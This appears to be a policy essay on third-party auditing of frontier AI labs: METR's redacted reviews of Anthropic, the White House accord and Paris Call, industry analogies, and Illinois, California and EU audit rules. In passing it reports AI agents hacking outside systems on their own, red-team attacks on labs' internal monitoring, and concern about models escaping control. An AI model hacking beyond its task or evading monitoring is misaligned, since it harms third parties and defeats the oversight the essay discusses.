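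Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected this, since the labs had been saying much the same in public. But people have good reasons to distrust a lab's claims about its own speed, and an outsider who found a larger number than expected is more convincing. The estimate was not really bad news for Anthropic, though. Its chief executive had already argued in September that AI was speeding up AI development and that labs should slow down, so letting METR publish the estimate is only weak evidence that the company would allow a finding it disliked.

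METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was less favorable to the company. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further, writing that by November the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

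The review also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it added that a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was therefore probably true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. A compliance auditor who checked only for false statements would not have flagged it.

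Anthropic also kept some control over what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but the check would have been useful to anyone who wanted to know whether the company's use of computing power matched what it says about safety.

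METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### What the public could not read

METR published its approach to agreements with labs on 14 October. In its November work, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Under such terms, a lab can't withhold evidence secretly. METR did not have these terms in all of its work that autumn.

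| METR's work in 2026 | What the lab could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Remove non-public information, except a general account of the scope and terms | OpenAI limited quotations from the agents' reasoning |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
| Review on misalignment, October | Block publication or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
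| Assessment of AI-accelerated research, November | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose this | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing when it had a veto, but it removed a great deal from the November report, over which it had less power. This is probably because the November team had seen many more secrets. An unredacted report can therefore mean either that the lab was open with readers or that the reviewer saw nothing worth redacting.

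In November, Anthropic redacted several key measurements, estimates of how much its algorithms had improved, and details of its forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow its research. METR said some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what was removed, but it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR wrote that the public now had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The redactions matter more because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure about it. Readers can't tell whether another expert would have concluded from the same data that the acceleration would soon stop.

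Cotra (2026) had made a broader version of this objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, speaking for herself and not for METR. She thought it was too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing", because labs do not make claims about risk that are standardised enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays secret, she argued, other researchers can't help develop the standards that auditors need.

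This is a strong argument for publishing as much as possible, but it doesn't show that METR should have refused the work. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report. He also suggested that the US Congress ask for the full version, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

The British Parliament was the first to ask for the full METR safety report. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, gave Anthropic a week to hand it over or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

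Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The letter did not go through the redactions one by one.

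Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. He also wrote that Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason is better than Byrne allows. If using AI to speed up AI research is dangerous, then helping five other companies do it would increase the danger, regardless of the effect on Anthropic's profits. This applies most clearly to improvements in algorithms. A forecast probably wouldn't help a rival much, though it might reveal what Anthropic plans to build.

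But the second request is much harder to refuse, because rivals would not see a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. Leaks are a real worry. According to its list of updates, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few committee members and an expert adviser read the report in a supervised room. The adviser would be essential, because most politicians would probably struggle to interpret evidence that divided METR's own researchers.

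### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about contact with METR (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the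 dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can have permission to work with METR and still send it something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a sensible rule more harshly against people who annoy it. Nobody could settle this without seeing the messages and the rules.

The dismissals could harm outside reviews even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who hears that a colleague was fired over contact with METR will probably say less at the next interview, or ask a lawyer first. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing what staff may tell an assessor. It could also promise to tell the assessor whenever it disciplines someone the assessor has interviewed, so the assessor could ask why.

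### Do labs fix what outsiders find?

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to measure how often labs act on outside evaluations. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

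Most of these findings were not warnings, so the researchers kept only the 211 that were unfavourable, concerned a particular model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under the labs' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a public response from the company to each of the 179. They counted only responses that were specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and that the company publicly linked to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers did little better, with some effect on policy documented for 40 of the 211 unfavourable findings and binding action in only one of those cases.

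Labs may have acted on some of the 86% of serious problems that were counted as getting no response. A lab that fixed a fault quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Labs may prefer quiet fixes because a public one confirms that there was a fault. Companies also had only a few months to act on findings from the summer of 2026 before the study came out. And the sample includes many academics who had no relationship with the lab, so the response rate could be higher for reviewers who work inside one.

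Even if labs had fixed half of the 154 without saying so, the other 77 would still make up a worrying 43% of the significant findings. The study's more secure conclusion is that customers and the rest of the public usually cannot check whether a lab did anything about a dangerous fault that an evaluator found.

METR's work has the same gap. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in the spring of 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI tested the system as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected the system it actually uses, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Checking would be relatively easy, because the people who found a vulnerability already know how to look for it. A lab that invites outsiders to attack its defences could agree to have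 them back a month later.

The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal rules for how companies respond to a finding, fix the problem and let someone verify the fix. These rules don't require better tests of AI models, so they are easier to introduce than most of the reforms that auditors want.

### The power to see, publish and stop

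Reviewers got more access than many people expected a few years ago. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts with raw reasoning, and Anthropic showed METR its forecasts and internal measurements of how training was going. Meta and Google have allowed less, but both joined the pilot study that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. However, all of this access depended on the labs' permission. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could study, and Anthropic withdrew a check it had already planned. A lab with something to hide could have used the same powers to keep reviewers away from it, and the reviewers' reports would have looked much the same.

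The reviewers could publish their conclusions more freely than the evidence behind them. METR told the public in May that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate, in October that its monitoring looked weaker in private, and in November that it had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. The right to disclose redactions also worked as METR intended, because Parliament could hardly have asked for the missing evidence without knowing that it was missing. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it has a reason to use this right cautiously.

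None of the known terms let reviewers stop a release, and that power would have been almost useless because their reviews came so late. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out 97 and 113 days after the date of the models they covered. By then METR had already published evaluations of two newer Anthropic models. If METR had found the July models dangerous, people would already have been using them or their successors for months.

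METR's view that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold did not oblige the company to do anything either, because Anthropic both writes the threshold and decides when a model has crossed it.

The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, could give a reviewer more weight. It can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for the August one. A reviewer the trustees appointed would report to people with some influence over the company's managers. This would be much weaker than a veto over releases, but the reviewer's warnings would reach someone who could ask the managers to act.

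## Can the labs, their customers or their insurers bring in audits without a law?

Labs, their customers and their insurers can probably bring in weak audits without a law. Six companies promised the White House in September 2026 that outsiders would check their safety controls, and in December they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. But a company that breaks this promise faces no set penalty, and no insurer, large customer or investor seems to insist on a safety audit of a frontier lab. The best precedent for private inspection is the American nuclear industry, but it had a regulator that could close plants and an insurer that charged badly run plants more, and American AI labs have no equivalent of either.

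### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

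The board committee could be quite useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The executives would have found such warnings harder to ignore if an auditor had been reporting to the board.

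Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). This is a little surprising, because Meta was not on the list of companies whose heads had backed embedded evaluators earlier that month. A lab might draft a joint pledge to avoid going first and being audited alone, or to keep the audits easy. No public evidence shows which motive mattered more to Meta.

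Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. No Chinese lab signed either.

Labs faced no obvious consequences for refusing to sign the accord, and they face none for signing it and then doing nothing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come in and examine these models, although the accord is an agreement to let auditors do that. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

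The administration has since sounded tougher. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The federal government buys AI and has many informal ways to make life difficult for a company, so a lab might well take the warning seriously. But an unspecified threat is a poor substitute for a penalty, because officials could use it against a company that has annoyed the president and spare one with terrible security.

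On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Promise in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
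| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Oversight by an independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply, and the standards are the company's own. At best this will produce compliance audits, which let companies make promises that are easy to keep. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

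As Desai pointed out, the accord also leaves independence undefined. The companies could have borrowed a definition from the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published its minimum conditions eleven days before the signing. These included financial independence, several evaluators at each lab, and freedom for evaluators to explain publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

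Anthropic and OpenAI had a head start on the other signers. When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, it mentioned the accord and said it was in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. OpenAI presented its own pilot as fulfilling the accord. The December deadline will therefore be a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, though any of them could meet it by signing a contract on December 31 for a three-week review of its paperwork.

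The accord may create a legal risk for its signers. American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a company that claims to have an outside auditor when it doesn't could face legal action. But this applies only to companies that made the promise, and only if the promise was specific enough to break. Microsoft and Amazon don't face this risk, and signers have a good reason to keep their next promise vague.

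In the earlier payoff model, the accord makes each lab more confident that its rivals will accept audits but does little to lower the payoff from refusing them. It will therefore be enough only if the labs are in an assurance game and believe each other.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, usually called the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and the final list of signers. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both agreements. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the earlier accord.

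On paper, part of the Paris Call is stronger than the accord. Its signers commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. Such standards would be much better than ones a lab wrote for itself, but few exist for frontier models, so the signers have little to comply with for now.

The paragraph on frontier developers is much weaker. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A lab that currently admits no outside evaluators could arguably keep refusing them without breaking this promise.

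The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. That criticism seems fair, but the signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This promise could still matter because a common format would make it easier for customers to compare labs, though the signers set no date for it.

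### An industry body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal of July 2026 on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers pay for. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects their books, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a similar body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN story that Rubio-Licht cites. Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which began before the alarm of September. The signers of the accord have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the talks could continue at those meetings.

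FINRA works because federal law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. A broker who refuses an inspection can lose the right to trade, whereas a lab that refused to join a voluntary AI body would lose only the use of that body's logo.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave on their own. Companies would also have to fix the faults that testers find, and testers would need a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* similarly distinguishes voluntary review, which may help people understand AI risks, from independent self-regulation, which helps companies manage them. BBB National Programs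 runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in drawing this distinction. Still, the distinction provides a good test for any body the labs set up, which is whether it can order a member that funds it to do something expensive.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, sometimes failed that test even with a federal agency overseeing it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which was the dealers' profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more. The dealers had a lot of influence over the association's committees, and in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to police them.

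### What rivals can lawfully agree

The Nasdaq case also shows why competition authorities worry when rivals meet to write rules. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. If labs agreed to hold back new models for safety, a court could reject their argument too.

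Private safety standards are usually lawful if the process for writing them is fair. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, once packed a standards meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that they could be liable to a maker of plastic conduit. The largest AI labs could also shut out competitors by writing an audit standard that only a company with billions of dollars could afford to meet, or one that no developer of freely downloadable models could pass.

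The president's presence does not exempt an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from government officials did not excuse an agreement to fix prices. FINRA is safer from antitrust claims because a federal agency supervises it under a statute.

An agreement that each lab will hire an auditor, or that all audit reports will use the same headings, probably carries little antitrust risk. Agreements to fix auditors' fees, coordinate release dates or refuse to do business with unaudited rivals are much riskier. Unfortunately, these are the agreements that would penalize labs for refusing audits. The contract described earlier, under which all five leading labs accept audits together, would probably survive an antitrust challenge if each lab could still decide when to release its models. A clause delaying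 every release until the auditor had finished would need more care.

Labs may also use antitrust law as an excuse for not agreeing on audits. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, a procedure known as a business review. A lab that says it wants to agree on audits but can't because of antitrust law should be willing to request a review.

### What insurers require

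Insurers have backed private testing before. In 1894, fire insurers in Chicago helped start what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, because they were paying for fires caused by bad wiring. An insurer that covered an AI lab's mistakes would have the same reason to inspect the lab, and could charge more or refuse cover if the lab kept the insurer's inspectors out.

So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including Great American and W.R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A month earlier it had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source disputed the figure. It also reported then that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

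Some insurance comes with an inspection. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a startup that combines AI standards with insurance, have launched a joint service that Desai describes as a promising step. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data, with a certificate for AI agents. The certificate requires new technical tests every three months, which is more often than most proposals for auditing labs would require. But it covers agents that businesses use, so a lab could earn it without showing anybody how it guards its weights or what its models do inside the company.

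Insurance also has a basic weakness for catastrophic risks, because the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. An insurer that sells a lab a $300 million policy loses the same amount whether the lab causes $300 million of damage or $300 billion. It will care most about the claims it expects to see, such as leaked data and bad advice, and little about how far the damage from a disaster could exceed that limit.

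Those expected claims might now include break-ins by AI agents into other companies' computers. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and that the plaintiffs argue it is no defence that the agents acted on their own. If courts agree, insurers may start to ask how a lab monitors its agents during testing. They would ask out of pure self-interest, but their questions would cover one of the more worrying parts of internal deployment.

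A rich lab can still do without insurance. On the day the accord was signed, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and a $300 million policy is worth at most 1% of that. An insurer therefore has little leverage when it threatens to withhold coverage. Insurers have more leverage over nuclear operators, which American law requires to carry insurance.

### What customers and investors require

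Large businesses routinely ask their software suppliers for SOC 2 reports or certificates showing that they manage information security properly. Labs that sell to businesses generally supply these, which is good evidence that buyers can make an outside check normal without a law. However, buyers are likely to demand mainly checks on risks to themselves. A bank wants to know that its data is safe, but it has much less reason to ask whether the lab's next model could help somebody build a weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

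Buyers also have a free-rider problem. Suppose one bank refuses to use any model from an unaudited lab. If the lab with the best model agrees to an audit, all its other customers benefit too. If it refuses, the bank has to use a worse model while its competitors use the best one. With only a handful of leading labs, few buyers will want to try this alone.

Some customers are large enough to press a lab to accept an audit. The federal government could put an audit clause in its contracts, and a lab that refused would lose significant revenue. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could do the same, since they resell other labs' models through their cloud services and each owns part of OpenAI or Anthropic. They would probably find it easier than a bank would to get a lab to admit an auditor. But all three also build models that compete with the ones they resell, so a lab might reasonably suspect their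 motives and seek legal advice.

Ordinary users have not applied much pressure either. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. But few of them could switch to an audited product, because they have no simple way to find out which products have been audited.

Investors receive warnings more often than audits. A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale cautioned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings partly protect the company, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk it disclosed. Investors can't tell from the warning whether Anthropic's controls are any good.

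Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will delay its own share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. Perhaps public investors would expect more than private ones do. But private investors were still discussing a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and there is no sign that they made an audit a condition of investing.

The banks that manage a share sale might be stricter. Under American law, they can be liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they made a reasonable investigation first. If a lab wanted to tell investors that its weights were secure, its banks would have good reason to want an outside opinion. They could also advise the lab to leave the claim out, which would cost less than getting that opinion.

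### Why nuclear operators let each other in

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year, the American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, and all of them joined. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, spend about two weeks at a plant every couple of years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but at a yearly meeting the chief executives hear how each other's plants have done, and by all accounts those with bad grades find it excruciating.

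Nuclear operators put up with inspections by other operators because they were, in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Another bad accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The operators were also mostly local monopolies at the time, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by showing a visitor from Georgia how it ran its plant. AI labs are also exposed to each other's accidents to some extent, but they compete for the same customers and staff. Musk's suggestion that labs test each other's models resembles INPO without the local monopolies that made such inspections painless.

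Plant owners had reasons beyond embarrassment to cooperate with INPO. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and took INPO's grades into account when it set premiums. Federal law makes every reactor owner contribute to the compensation after a large accident, even one at another owner's plant. Most importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this mattered. INPO criticised the plant for years, and the managers of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. The board might have gone on ignoring INPO if the NRC had not shut the plant, but INPO's assessment may also have stopped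 the board from blaming a few operators and keeping the same managers.

American reactors ran much more reliably after INPO began work, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from those of the regulator and the insurer. INPO and the NRC also both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

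Offshore drilling, a more competitive industry than nuclear power, has tried to copy the idea. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled partly on INPO. It warned that oil companies had more secrets to keep from each other than nuclear operators did, and that the American Petroleum Institute should not run the new body because it was the industry's lobbyist. The industry then set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. AI labs that want people to trust their own body could fairly easily keep it separate from their lobbyists.

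### When the careless sign up first

No regulator or insurer backed the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme four years later and required members to follow safety and environmental codes. During the programme's first decade the association relied mostly on members' own reports of their progress and expelled no member for failing to meet the codes.

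In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires. The industry later began to require outside certification.

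Other research is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that Responsible Care raised the toxicity-weighted pollution of members' plants by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate paper that year, they found that it cut accidents by roughly two thirds. Perhaps members had a stronger incentive to help each other prevent explosions, because an explosion at one plant hurts the whole industry's reputation, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI labs might cooperate well on preventing another spectacular hack but badly on dangers that outsiders wouldn't notice for years.

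Trust seals for websites are a purer example of the same problem, because each site chose whether to buy one. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) compared sites that held a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with an independent database of sites that sent spam or spread unwanted software. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The Better Business Bureau's seal, which was harder to get, did not have this problem. The Federal Trade Commission later found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised.

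An example with invented numbers shows how a seal can attract the wrong companies. Suppose customers are 75% sure that a careful company is safe and 40% sure that a careless one is. A seal that any company can get raises both figures to 80%, as long as customers don't know how easy it is to get. The careful company gains 5 points of trust and the careless one gains 40. If the seal's price equals the value of 10 points of trust, only the careless company buys it.

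If the check is strict, a careful company passes 95% of the time and a careless one only 15%. A pass is then worth more, because it makes customers 95% sure that a company is careful. The careful company can expect to gain 19 points of customer confidence and the careless one about 3, so at the same price only the careful company applies. A public record of failures would deter careless companies even more.

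A voluntary scheme therefore tends to attract careless companies when the check is easy to pass, customers can't tell that it is, and careful companies already have a good reputation. The accord has some of these features. A lab that lets METR read its internal messages and a lab that pays a consultant to read its policies can both truthfully announce that they have hired an external auditor. The second lab probably needs the announcement more, and it pays much less for it.

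The problem is less severe than it was for TRUSTe, because six large companies have already signed and the public can watch what each does. The companies could make their announcements more meaningful by naming their auditors and publishing what the auditors may examine and when they will report. A careless lab could still sign the contract, but the public would be able to see how limited its audit was.

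## What would a legal duty to be audited change?

A legal duty to be audited would remove most of the disadvantage of going first, because a lab's main rivals would have to accept audits too. It could also give auditors a right of access, so they wouldn't need the lab's permission. But a law can't quickly produce good auditors or an agreed standard, and a badly written one could give lenient audits the state's approval. As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only American state that will require frontier labs to hire auditors, starting in 2028. A much more demanding federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

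### Illinois: a yearly check against the lab's own rules

SB 315 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from 1 January 2028 an outside auditor must report every year on whether each lab has substantially complied with the act. The auditor must describe any material departures and assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real power. This is only a compliance audit, because the act requires each lab to follow a safety framework that the lab itself writes.

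The auditor has a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the lab publishes under the act. But the lab can forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. An auditor who can't take notes might struggle to write an accurate report about a thousand incident logs, so a lab could use these security rules to weaken an audit without refusing access.

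A lab can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. These rules would probably not exclude METR, which takes no money from labs. Accenture is a harder case because it buys a lot of Anthropic's software and plans to invest heavily in evaluating it. Accenture might qualify as Anthropic's auditor if "financial interest" means only owning shares, but not if it covers a large business relationship. Under either reading, the lab still chooses and pays its auditor.

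Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward, but nobody in government automatically sees what it removed.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the five-lab game, the effect of a penalty depended on how it compared with the full cost of an audit, including losses from delay and leaked secrets. A $1 million fine may well exceed the auditor's fee, but it is tiny compared with those losses. Labs that obey will probably do so because they don't want to be known for breaking a safety law.

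### California: rules for auditors

California took almost the opposite approach. It will regulate auditors, but it doesn't make frontier labs hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813 (Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), lets the state recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs). Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. IVOs must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The state will convene working groups to identify safety standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors", because they would assess whether a system does better than the legal minimum.

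The other law, AB 1405, covers audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. The state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on auditors must register before carrying out such an audit, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The public will be able to report auditors' misconduct through the registry, according to CalMatters.

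California's frontier law, SB 53, doesn't require audits, so registered auditors may have no frontier labs to audit under it. They may find work under another law, SB 1119, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo outside child-safety audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Illinois will therefore require audits without licensing auditors, while California will vet auditors but not require frontier labs to hire them. A lab could choose a California-recognised IVO for its Illinois audit, so that readers would at least know someone had vetted the auditor.

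Business groups in California made much the same complaint as NetChoice did in Illinois. According to a hearing report by Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry could create distrust. This is a better argument against a registry than against an audit duty, because a registry without standards may only give bad auditors an official-looking number, a problem the state has until 2029 to prevent.

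Virginia legislators took up the same idea in HB 797, a bill on IVOs. The bill had presumably not become law by September, since McNerney's office called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation.

### What Europe asks of outside evaluators

The European Union's AI Act covers models offered in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Developers must test any model that poses "systemic risk" and reduce its dangers. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply.

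Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers should bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. They have to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, with 20 business days as a benchmark for most tests. They also can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on them.

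A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception addresses the complaint that a lab in Illinois could be fined because nobody suitable was available, but it also gives labs some reason not to search thoroughly.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the act, but the act doesn't require outside evaluators, so Meta may be able to rely on its own tests.

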